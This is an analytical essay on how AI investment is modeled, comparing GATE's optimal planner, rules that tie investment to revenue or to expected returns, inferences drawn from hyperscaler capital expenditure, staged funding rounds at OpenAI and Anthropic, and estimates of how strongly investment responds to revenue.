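A real economy is unlikely to follow this plan. *GATE* puts the world's saving at about 27% of output, and AI would take nearly all of that saving. On GATE's default settings, just replacing worn-out buildings and machines costs about $29 trillion a year. People would have to consume far less or leave many of those buildings and machines unreplaced.

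In the same simulation, the world economy grows 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider this extremely unlikely, and the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who discussed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), put the chance at about one in a thousand. The planner spends so much in 2025 because such growth is coming, so someone who rejects the growth forecast has little reason to accept $25 trillion as the right amount to invest.

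### Three add-ons that make the planner more cautious

While developing GATE, Epoch AI's researchers found that the basic model produced implausibly fast growth, so they built three optional add-ons to temper it.

The first add-on accounts for research that benefits other people. A company that finds a better algorithm rarely keeps all the gains, because competitors copy it. The add-on therefore makes the planner undervalue research by a factor that users can set between 2 and 20. The planner uses this undervaluation to make one plan for the whole simulation and never revises it, even when research turns out to be more productive than expected.

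Potlogea and Ho set the factor to 10 and found that initial investment barely changed. GATE's equations suggest two reasons. The add-on applies only to research, so the planner still counts the full benefit of every chip. Research also has steeply diminishing returns in the model, where the rate of progress is proportional to spending^0.14. If the planner counts only a tenth of research spending, expected progress falls by just 28%, because 10^(−0.14) is 0.72. (The equation printed in the paper leaves out a division by the factor. Taken literally, it would make research look more rewarding, which is clearly not the intention.)

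The second add-on makes the planner unsure how much of the economy AI can ever automate. The user lists several possible limits and gives each a probability. AI progress looks the same under all of them until it reaches the lowest limit. If AI gets past that limit, the planner rules it out and scales up the remaining probabilities. For example, suppose the planner gives a 50% chance to a limit of half of all tasks, 30% to a limit of 80%, and 20% to full automation. Once AI can do more than half of all tasks, the last two become 60% and 40%. (Epoch AI's documentation uses the same example but arrives at 55% and 45%, because it divides the rejected probability equally instead of following the paper's formula.)

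In the simulation, the most optimistic possibility on the list is always true, so investors can be too cautious but never too optimistic.

Potlogea and Ho tested an even chance that AI would stop at 30% of tasks instead of reaching full automation. Together with the research add-on, this lowered initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around 20 times the actual level. Investment stays high partly because the planner would gain a lot even if automation stopped at 30%. Under the model's production function, going from 10% to 30% automation would raise output by about half if digital workers were plentiful, even without any new buildings or machines. This increase would be worth more than $50 trillion a year.

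The third add-on stops people from changing jobs. In the basic model, workers whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks, where they relieve the bottleneck. With the add-on, they never work again. If AI supplies unlimited workers for half of all tasks and ordinary capital stays the same, output rises 3.1-fold when people can move but only twofold when they can't. Moving immediately and never working again are both extreme assumptions, and the truth is presumably in between.

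The drop to 15% doesn't include this third add-on, which could raise or lower early investment. It makes partial automation less rewarding, since the people displaced produce nothing, but makes removing the remaining bottlenecks more valuable. Potlogea and Ho found that with all three add-ons switched on, the economy grew 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, and more than 30% a year at around full automation.

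### Underinvestment or a misleading model

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also write that they can't identify the gap's main cause, and that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see. If investors are spending too little by mistake, spending should rise toward GATE's optimum as they notice. But if GATE omits costs or risks that investors know about, that optimum is too high and actual spending may never approach it.

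In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub explains that the planner's answer would also be a forecast of what competitive markets do if people could trade and insure against every future risk, setting aside research benefits that spill over to others. Real markets fall well short of this. For example, nobody can sell a share of the wages that AI might earn in 2040, so a company has to raise money from investors who may doubt that it will ever receive those wages.

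Potlogea and Ho suggest several things that could be holding investors back. One is the expectation of heavy taxes on AI profits. GATE's planner keeps everything, while a real investor keeps only what is left after tax. The adjustment cost equation gives a rough idea of how large the loss would have to be. The planner keeps adding capacity until one more unit costs as much as it is worth, and that cost is (1 + 2x)^3 times the normal price. For the best level of spending to fall 30-fold, the value of a unit to whoever pays for it has to fall to around a tenth. (This ignores research spending and holds the rest of the plan fixed.)

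It doesn't seem unreasonable for investors to expect to keep only a tenth of the value that their chips create. Taxes alone probably wouldn't take the rest, but customers can take much of it, because competition forces AI companies to pass on their savings, as the rapid fall in AI prices suggests. The first add-on applies a factor of ten to research, where it makes little difference. Applying it to chips as well might close most of the gap. Golub recommends a similar extension that would let users add taxes and subsidies on investment, which he thinks could have large effects on timelines.

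Regulation is a weaker explanation if it only limits which jobs AI may do. A law that reserved 70% of tasks for people would have much the same effect as a technical limit that kept AI to 30% of tasks, and a 50% chance of such a limit still leaves investment at 15% of output. Delays could matter more, because in GATE AI can start a task as soon as it is capable of doing it. If approval or adoption takes another five years, less than a quarter of the chips bought today will still be working when AI can start. Investors who expect long delays therefore have reason to buy most of their chips later.

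The same reasoning applies to robotics. GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, which Epoch AI identifies in its launch post as a source of unrealistic predictions. AI can't lay bricks or repair pipes until someone builds the robots, and Potlogea and Ho note that the cost of automating such work is uncertain. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell argues that full automation would require replacing nearly all of today's capital with a different kind. A planner who also had to pay for this replacement would probably spend less on chips at the start and more on robots later.

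Behavioral explanations are the hardest to test. Potlogea and Ho mention dislike of unknown risks, the assumption that things will continue as normal, and the tendency to copy others, any of which could explain a gap of any size if it were strong enough. But if investors were just slow to see AI's potential, spending should keep climbing toward the optimum. It rose from about 0.2% of world output in 2024, by GATE's starting figure, to 0.9% in 2026, but Goldman Sachs projects only 1.3% for 2027 and 1.4% for 2028. Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP, according to Goldman Sachs, and even 5% would be only a third of the lower optimum.

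Competition could also push investment up. Golub notes that when the winner takes most of the market, companies may overinvest early to improve their chances of becoming a monopoly. Fradkin guesses that the opposite effect is stronger, with companies underinvesting because they capture too little of the value they create. Benzell is more concerned about waste, since rival developers repeat each other's training runs. GATE's single planner never trains the same model twice, so each dollar achieves more than it would among competing labs. Benzell would divide GATE's training figures by five, for the five leading labs.

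In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt objects that GATE effectively ignores superhuman AI, which could do research faster and better than people and might speed up the construction of chip factories. Even the model's most aggressive preset was much slower than his median forecast. If he is right, the payoff from AI is larger than GATE assumes, and the planner would probably invest even more. That would widen the gap between the planner's spending and actual spending, so these omissions can't explain why actual spending is so low.

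The second reading seems better supported. GATE leaves out taxes on profits, price competition, delays in adoption and the cost of robots, all of which would make a sensible investor spend less than the planner. Some underinvestment is still quite possible, since companies don't capture the full benefits of their research. But the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much they underinvest, because nobody has added the missing factors to the model and solved it again. Golub adds that companies ignore some of the harm AI could do, so investment below GATE's optimum isn't necessarily too low for society.

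Investment follows a different path in DICE-AI, another optimizing model, described in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026). The optimal share of output to invest in AI first falls and then rises. It falls because AI contributes less to general innovation as new ideas get harder to find, an effect that GATE leaves out by keeping general productivity constant. The later rise occurs because the benefits of automation build up gradually. Assuming that investment is optimal therefore doesn't determine whether most of it comes early or late.

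Benzell would drop the optimization and let users enter a saving rate instead. He argues that the planner only determines how much the economy saves, and does so in a confusing and unrealistic way. Automation would shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can change national saving by running deficits.

His version would be easier to understand and to compare with data. Investment would still rise as AI enlarged the economy, so it would remain partly endogenous. But with a constant saving rate, it would no longer rise in anticipation of what AI might earn later, and that anticipation is the main thing GATE adds to earlier models. As a compromise, a modeler could keep the planner and add a cost for large year-to-year changes in the AI budget. This would prevent the jump to 24% in the first year, but the modeler would have to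 choose the size of that cost, probably by fitting it to past spending.

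## Expected returns or realized revenue as the driver of investment

GATE's planner spends trillions of dollars before AI generates any extra revenue. A company that couldn't borrow or sell shares could spend only what its customers had already paid. AI developers fall between these extremes, and where they fall determines how quickly a breakthrough increases funding for computation.

### The two rules and two test cases

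Under a reinvestment rule, spending is a multiple of the revenue that AI has already earned:

investment(t) = m × AI revenue(t − 1)

If m stays constant, investment grows at the same rate as revenue did a year earlier. A developer funded only by its own revenue also has to pay salaries and other costs, so its m is below 1. A higher m usually means that the developer also has outside funding.

Past revenue doesn't appear in the expected-returns rule. Firms keep investing until the last dollar only just pays for itself:

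1 = sum over future years s of E[extra profit in year t + s from one more dollar] ÷ (1 + r)^s

E is the expected value and r is the yearly return investors require. Firms fund the best projects first, so each additional dollar earns less than the one before. When prospects improve, more projects are worth funding.

To compare the rules, suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and invests $10 billion under either one. Under the reinvestment rule, m is then 0.5. Under the expected-returns rule, suppose investing I billion dollars yields future profits with a present value of 2k × √(10 × I) billion dollars, where k measures how good the prospects are and starts at 1. The last dollar invested yields k × √(10 ÷ I) dollars, so the developer invests until this falls to one dollar, at I = 10k².

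In year 1, a breakthrough doubles the profit that any investment will eventually make, so k rises to 2. But customers need two years to reorganize their work around the new AI, so revenue doesn't double until year 3. With a required return of 15%, each year of waiting divides k by 1.15.

| Year | Revenue | Investment under reinvestment | Investment under expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
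| 1 (breakthrough) | $20 billion | $10 billion | $23 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| 3 (revenue arrives) | $40 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |

The developer that reinvests revenue raises its budget three years after the breakthrough. In Davidson's simulations, the median time from 20% to full automation is also about three years, so on that timescale reinvestment would add almost nothing to the decisive training runs. The developer that invests based on expected returns more than doubles its budget at once, and would do the same if investors mistakenly believed there had been a breakthrough.

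Suppose that progress stalls while revenue keeps rising because more customers adopt existing AI. Revenue rises from $20 billion to $30 billion in year 1 and $40 billion in year 2. New training runs hardly improve the product, so the profit from further investment halves and k falls to 0.5. The reinvesting developer increases its budget to $15 billion in year 2 and $20 billion in year 3. The expected-returns developer immediately cuts its budget to $2.5 billion.

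The cut applies only to spending on developing better AI. Developers also need chips to serve new customers, and buying those chips can be very profitable when progress has stalled. Total capital expenditure could therefore rise in this case under both rules, even as the expected-returns developer's training budget collapses.

### Models with a developer that reinvests

Neither Davidson's Full Takeoff Model nor *GATE* includes an AI developer that earns revenue and reinvests it. The AI Futures Model includes revenue, but that revenue doesn't fund anything. Epoch AI's *the case for multi decade ai timelines* uses Nvidia's revenue as a measure of progress, not a source of funding, and extrapolates its trend to the point where remote work is automated.

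Timeline models with a reinvesting developer are hard to find. The nearest equivalent is the theoretical model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). It has a loop from capability to output to computation and back to capability, where output can mean GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. The paper calls it self-evident that the loop already operates at the firm level.

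A simplified version of the loop shows when reinvestment makes growth accelerate. Suppose 1% more training compute makes AI a% more capable, and 1% more capability raises revenue by b%. If the firm always spends the same share of revenue on compute, and old chips don't wear out, then

dT/dt ∝ T^(a × b)

where T is the stock of training compute. Its growth rate rises over time if a × b is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. If ten times the compute brings in 20 times the revenue, a × b is 1.3 and growth accelerates. If it brings in only five times the revenue, a × b is 0.7 and growth slows down. The full model also has loops through data and better algorithms, which add to this one and make acceleration easier to reach.

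Cunningham and colleagues don't derive arrival dates from this. When they calibrate their model, they mostly leave out the economic loops, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a path over time. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. But research funding in the simulation comes from higher output in general, not from an AI developer's sales.

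Two other models include developers with their own budgets but address different questions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI companies whose research budgets combine market revenue with money from funders. The market grows 3% a round however good the AI gets, so better AI can win a company customers without enlarging the market. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) applies the expected-returns rule to a monopolist choosing how much data and compute to put into a language model, knowing that a better model will attract more demand. A timeline modeler could use either as a component.

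### Inferring AI's productivity from investment

GATE uses the expected-returns rule to calculate how much to invest, given what AI will be able to do. Wachter and Wachter apply the rule in reverse, using what companies are investing to calculate how productive AI must have become for the last dollar to break even.

Their economy has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Each produces output Y from capital K, with productivity z:

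Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

In the AI sector, productivity occasionally jumps in a "rare boom". The other sector has no booms. AI capital loses 25% of its value each year and investors require a 15% return, so the last dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year:

(1/3) × (z ÷ K)^(2/3) = 0.15 + 0.25

The right side of the equation is constant, so the ratio of productivity to capital, z ÷ K, must be constant too. If productivity doubles, companies want twice as much capital. This lets Wachter and Wachter infer the size of a boom from how much companies expand.

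They use the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. In 2022 the five companies invested $155 billion, which the model treats as just enough to replace worn-out capital. The stock was therefore $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they are expected to invest $2,452 billion. If productivity has jumped by a factor x, that money has to cover a year's wear on the old stock, the expansion to x times its size, and three years' wear on the larger stock:

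2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × x)

The solution is x = 2.7. About three quarters of the $2,452 billion consists of forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027, and none of the companies had issued formal guidance for 2027. If the companies invest only as much in 2027 as in 2026, x falls to 2.4.

Another simplification has the opposite effect and, as the paper acknowledges, makes its estimate of the boom too low. The formula assumes that the companies expand all at once in the first year, but actual investment has risen every year since 2024, and money spent later has had less time to lose value. Tracking the stock year by year, with 25% wear, makes it about 3.5 times as large by the end of 2027.

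A 2.7-fold jump in the AI sector's output adds only about 5% to GDP at first, because the sector produced about 3% of output before the boom. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that another boom of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI productivity compared with before | Added GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
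| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 58% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average is about 26%. (The paper's introduction gives roughly 40 points for the singularity scenario, but its abstract and results have 58.)

Only the 5% comes from investment between 2024 and 2027. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probabilities because they represent maximum uncertainty, and they assume that investors didn't anticipate the later booms when they made their plans. If the chance were 10% in each year instead, the moderate scenario would have a probability of 81% and the singularity scenario 1%, and the model would fit the investment data equally well. Current spending therefore doesn't imply a quarter chance of 58% growth by 2030.

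The model uses stock prices for the years after 2030. The S&P 500's dividend yield and an assumed 8% return imply that dividends will grow about 7% a year. A 4% chance each year of a boom that adds 169% to productivity would produce that growth. This estimate is weaker evidence than the investment figures because the index also includes hundreds of companies outside AI.

### Overinvestment from rivalry or error

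Wachter and Wachter point out that the calculation identifies the productivity jump managers expect. If managers are too optimistic, the last dollar invested doesn't break even and the actual jump is smaller. The paper's example is the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable than customers turned out to need. The same method would have implied a large productivity gain from that investment.

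Companies can also overinvest without being wrong about the technology, if each builds as though it will win most of the market. Suppose the five companies end up with twice the capital that their shared market can support. The true jump is then 1.35-fold instead of 2.7-fold, and the AI sector adds about 2% to GDP instead of 5%. By the model's equation, the last dollar of capital brings in 25 cents a year instead of 40, which covers depreciation but leaves investors with no return.

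Wachter and Wachter respond to this worry by repeating the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so every company's plans are large compared with its own past. But this result doesn't rule out overbuilding. Oracle could plan to grow sixfold by taking customers from Amazon, and Amazon could plan to keep them, even if neither expected much of a boom in the sector.

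The error could also go the other way, because cautious managers may invest less than would pay off, and a monopolist may hold back capacity to keep prices high. The jump would then be larger than 2.7-fold. We can't tell from investment data alone which error is bigger.

In the model's simple version, the five companies' capital stock grows by about $1 trillion. If each added dollar has to earn 40 cents a year before depreciation, the companies need to earn roughly $420 billion more a year. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was about $24 billion a year in March. These figures don't show that the cloud companies have overinvested, because those companies have many other customers and use AI in their own products. But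 AI income probably still has to grow several times over for the investment to break even.

### Money in stages

A single change in beliefs also doesn't explain well how investment has risen. With standard adjustment costs, companies that discovered a boom would expand fastest at first and then slow down. Wachter and Wachter note that investment has instead accelerated, and they leave the reason to future research. Possible causes include long construction times and funders releasing money in stages as evidence comes in.

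Epoch AI expects investors to increase their investment in roughly tenfold steps. It points to early 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure all at once, and investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

A made-up example shows why staging makes a risky project easier to fund. A $1 trillion computing cluster will return $3 trillion if demand for AI is strong and nothing if it is weak. Investors think strong demand has a 30% chance, which makes the expected return $900 billion, so they refuse to fund the cluster.

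Now suppose they can build a first part for $100 billion and watch its revenue. Revenue meets its target 80% of the time if demand is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak. By Bayes' rule, meeting the target raises the chance of strong demand from 30% to 63%:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The remaining $900 billion then has an expected return of about $1.9 trillion, so investors spend it. If revenue misses the target, the chance of strong demand falls to 10% and they stop investing. At the outset, the staged plan has an expected profit of $278 billion, ignoring the cost of waiting.

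In this example, the revenue from the first stage could be quite small and still release $900 billion. It matters as evidence about future demand, while under the reinvestment rule it matters as a source of cash. A modeler can combine the two:

investment(t) = m × AI revenue(t − 1) + outside money(expected returns, given revenue so far)

In the breakthrough case, this developer would get some extra money immediately from funders who trust demonstrations, and more when revenue arrives in year 3. In the stalled case, rising revenue might mislead funders into continuing to pay for larger training runs until they noticed that new models weren't much better.

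Staging slows investment because investors have to wait for each project to open before they can judge it. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in computation adds about a year to this wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Investors could move faster if they had evidence that arrived before revenue, such as benchmarks that reliably predict it.

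Other forecasts also make continued scaling conditional on revenue. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that computation will keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense. In *Slowdown After 2028*, funding can't keep up its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic raise money

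OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money in large rounds, each at a higher valuation than the one before. The table uses company announcements collected by Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*

| Date | Company | New money | Valuation | Revenue at an annual rate | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | not announced | |
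| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | over $5 billion | under 37 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion (committed) | $852 billion | about $24 billion | 36 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | over $47 billion | under 21 |

Anthropic's three rounds fit the idea of staged funding well. Investors came back twice within nine months, each time after revenue had roughly tripled, and each time supplied more than twice as much as in the previous round. Over the whole period, revenue rose about ninefold and the valuation about fivefold, probably because investors had already expected much of the revenue growth.

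The spending commitments are too large for past revenue to explain. In March 2026, OpenAI's new commitments equaled about five years of revenue at its current rate. Peterson also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. A developer limited to reinvesting its revenue couldn't plan to run such a deficit.

Peterson calculates how much revenue investors would have to expect to justify the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. He assumes that a valuation equals the present value of a company's future cash, much as Wachter and Wachter assume that investment breaks even. If investors require a 15% annual return and 25% of revenue eventually becomes free cash, OpenAI needs yearly revenue of $1.32 trillion after ten years and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion. If they require a 10% return and 40% of revenue becomes free cash, the figures fall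 to $347 billion and $386 billion. Both pairs of assumptions are defensible, so the valuations are only a rough guide to the revenue investors expect.

Doubling current revenue lowers the revenue needed in year ten by only 2% to 3%, and about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after that year. Current revenue matters to these investors mainly for what it suggests about growth.

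Funders also respond to price. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), after first seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). It was still trying to complete a $20 billion round in early December, according to Pritchard (2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*).

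Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a simple account of why developers need outside money even when their products are profitable, which Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, examines. Each model earns back about twice what it cost to train, but the company is meanwhile paying for a successor that costs ten times as much. The old model's revenue covers a fifth of that cost and funders supply the rest. In general,

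share of the next training run that funders pay for = 1 − 2 ÷ (cost of the next run ÷ cost of the last run)

If costs rise 3.5-fold from one model to the next, outside funders pay 43% of the new model's cost. If costs double, the developer can pay the full cost itself. The formula ignores the cost of serving customers and of research that doesn't lead to a product, so actual developers need more outside funding than it implies.

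Anthropic's revenue came much closer to covering its costs between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the company lost more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, so its costs were about 2.7 times its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, so its costs were only 3% above its revenue. It had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, and Rijo attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term computing. A reinvestment rule with a constant m, fitted to 2025, would have predicted far too much spending in 2026.

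However, Anthropic's long-term contracts still depend on expected growth. Rijo puts its computing commitments at $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to an earlier Reuters report cited by Peterson, Anthropic had commitments of at least $518 billion and would have to pay about 80% of that even if it didn't use the capacity. Equity investors can reconsider at each funding round, but Anthropic can't easily cancel capacity it has already ordered.

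### Cloud companies and their other profits

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computation, so cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft make much of the capital investment behind it. These companies can pay for data centers out of profits from advertising, online shopping and business software, so they don't have to wait for AI revenue or persuade new investors before each expansion. They could increase investment after a breakthrough as quickly as the expected-returns rule implies, and if progress stalled, they could keep building for longer than a developer that depends on funding rounds.

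The companies' other profits are large but limited, and Epoch AI finds that capital expenditure already takes most of them. Suppose capital expenditure is 80% of profits and keeps growing 70% a year, while profits grow 20%. After one more year, capital expenditure would exceed profits by 13%. The companies would then have to draw on cash or borrow, and AI revenue would matter more because lenders would ask about it.

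The cloud companies also fund the developers that rent from them. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia, as well as a partnership with Amazon and an agreement to secure computing from Nvidia. Anthropic's $65 billion round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. Some of this money returns to the investors as payment for chips and computing time, so Amazon and Nvidia can profit even if their OpenAI shares do badly.

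Revenue is harder to interpret when AI suppliers invest in their own customers. If Amazon invests in OpenAI and OpenAI spends the money on Amazon's cloud, Amazon reports more AI revenue without any new demand from the public. A reinvestment rule applied to cloud revenue would then raise projected investment further. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) adds that a "capital subsidy" lets alliances such as Microsoft and OpenAI use pricing and extra capacity to win business customers. Some of those customers may buy less once prices have to cover the full cost of replacing the chips. The better measure for a timeline model is therefore what end users pay for AI, preferably at prices that cover the cost of serving them.

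## Measuring how strongly investment responds to capability and revenue

A modeler who lets AI's success pay for more computation has to decide how strong the response is. Economists usually express this as an elasticity, which here means the percentage change in investment that goes with a 1% change in revenue. For changes as large as those in AI, logarithms give a consistent figure:

elasticity = ln(investment after ÷ investment before) ÷ ln(revenue after ÷ revenue before)

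If revenue triples and investment doubles, the elasticity is ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 0.63. (Dividing the percentage increases, 100% by 200%, gives 0.5, but splitting the same growth into two steps changes that result.) With an elasticity of 0.63, investment grows about 4.3-fold when revenue grows tenfold. The reinvestment rule with a constant multiple m has an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is between 0 and 1, investment grows more slowly than revenue.

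The elasticity with respect to capability uses the same formula, with a measure of what AI can do in place of revenue. Capability has no natural unit, so the result depends on the measure chosen. The five largest investors raised their capital expenditure by 69% in 2025, a continuous rate of 52%. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, a continuous rate of 119% a year, so the elasticity with respect to time horizon is 0.44. Effective compute grew at a continuous rate of about 275% a year, which gives an elasticity of 0.19. Each elasticity is usable only in a model that measures capability the same way.

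If a capability index has an arbitrary zero point, percentage changes in it are meaningless, so the modeler has to use the change in investment per point. The AI Futures Project estimates that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. If the elasticity of investment with respect to revenue is 0.63, investment grows 4.3-fold over those 15 points. This calculation assumes that capability affects investment only through revenue, which leaves out funders who respond to demonstrations.

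### Capital expenditure and AI revenue since 2022

Wachter and Wachter take the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle mainly from company filings and forecasts. The most useful revenue series is the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, which probably receive more than half of what customers pay for generative AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives these sales at an annual rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For 2022, the table uses the $28 million that OpenAI earned that year. The 2026 figure adds OpenAI's $50 billion annual rate, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), to four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

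| Year | Capital expenditure, five companies | AI revenue, annual rate at year's end | Capital expenditure ÷ revenue | Elasticity, from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | $0.03 billion | | |
| 2023 | $150 billion | $2.1 billion | 71 | about 0 |
| 2024 | $226 billion | $6.5 billion | 35 | 0.36 |
| 2025 | $381 billion | $30 billion | 13 | 0.34 |
| 2026 | $755 billion (forecast) | $118 billion (autumn) | 6 | 0.50 |

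From 2023 to 2026, capital expenditure grew fivefold and revenue grew 56-fold, which gives an elasticity of capital expenditure with respect to revenue of 0.40. Over the same period, the multiple m in the reinvestment rule fell from 71 to 6.

The companies have raised their spending plans since the $755 billion forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected in October to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Adding $65 billion for Oracle brings the total to about $795 billion and raises the 2026 elasticity to 0.54. The elasticity would fall to 0.46 if AI revenue reached $150 billion by the end of December.

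Other data give similar results for the same years. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* lists somewhat higher spending ($416 billion in 2025), which gives an elasticity of 0.36 for that year instead of 0.34. OpenAI's full-year revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The elasticity is 0.41 when calculated with OpenAI's revenue alone.

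The choice of what to compare matters much more. One version uses revenue growth from the year before, because a company that waits for revenue before it invests responds to last year's growth. Another subtracts spending that has little to do with AI. Wachter and Wachter note that the $150 billion or so of 2022 and 2023 also paid for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. If that part stayed constant, AI capital expenditure was $76 billion in 2024, $231 billion in 2025 and $605 billion in 2026. A third version allows for growth that would have happened anyway. Vanguard's figures show capital expenditure rising about 17% a year from 2020 to 2023, when AI revenue was tiny, so one can subtract that rate before dividing.

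| Method | Elasticity in 2025 | Elasticity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All capital expenditure, same year's revenue growth | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| All capital expenditure, previous year's revenue growth | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Capital expenditure above $150 billion | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Growth in capital expenditure above the 2020–2023 trend | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The last two versions are both reasonable, but in 2025 one is three times as large as the other. For a model that tracks only AI chips and data centers, the version that subtracts $150 billion is closer to the right quantity, although nobody knows how much of the money went to AI.

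Developers' own spending on computation responds more strongly to revenue than total capital expenditure does. According to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's grows threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that since each company passed $1 billion in revenue, its revenue has grown about tenfold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI. Dividing the logarithm of spending growth by the logarithm of revenue growth gives elasticities of 0.60 for Anthropic and 0.90 for OpenAI, although the periods for spending and revenue don't match. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times as high in 2026 as a year earlier, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (2026), and using that growth rate gives an elasticity of 0.56.

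The elasticity is above 1 when measured against the cloud companies' total revenue. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* finds that capital expenditure at the same five companies has grown more than twice as fast as their total revenue since 2021. A modeler who takes an elasticity from one of these comparisons and applies it to a different kind of revenue could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Why these ratios don't measure cause and effect

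Investment also produces revenue, so growth follows two equations:

growth of investment = ε × growth of revenue + v

growth of revenue = a × growth of investment + u

Here ε is the elasticity the modeler wants, a is the effect of investment on revenue, v stands for changes in investors' appetite unrelated to revenue, and u for changes in demand unrelated to investment. If only demand changes, the observed ratio equals ε. If only appetite changes, it equals 1/a, whatever ε is. When both change independently, a regression of investment growth on revenue growth gives a weighted average of the two. If ε is 0.2 and a is 0.8, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.25.

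Expectations create a similar problem. If a breakthrough convinces investors to double their spending and also triples revenue, the observed elasticity of investment with respect to revenue is 0.63, even if no investor looks at revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before revenue rose to more than $47 billion a year by May. In yearly data this looks like investment responding to revenue, although many lenders committed before revenue rose.

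Suppliers also helped fund that expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion in debt to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic, and the chip supplier Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. That part of the debt mostly pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. Some of the gap exists because the lenders without that support are also repaid last. An elasticity estimated from this period therefore partly reflects Broadcom's willingness to take on risk to sell its products, and might not hold if suppliers became more cautious.

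The companies that invest often aren't the ones that earn the revenue in the table. Meta, for example, expects to spend at least $135 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, but none of its income is in the revenue series. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so these cloud companies see demand directly. But they also see demand from thousands of other customers.

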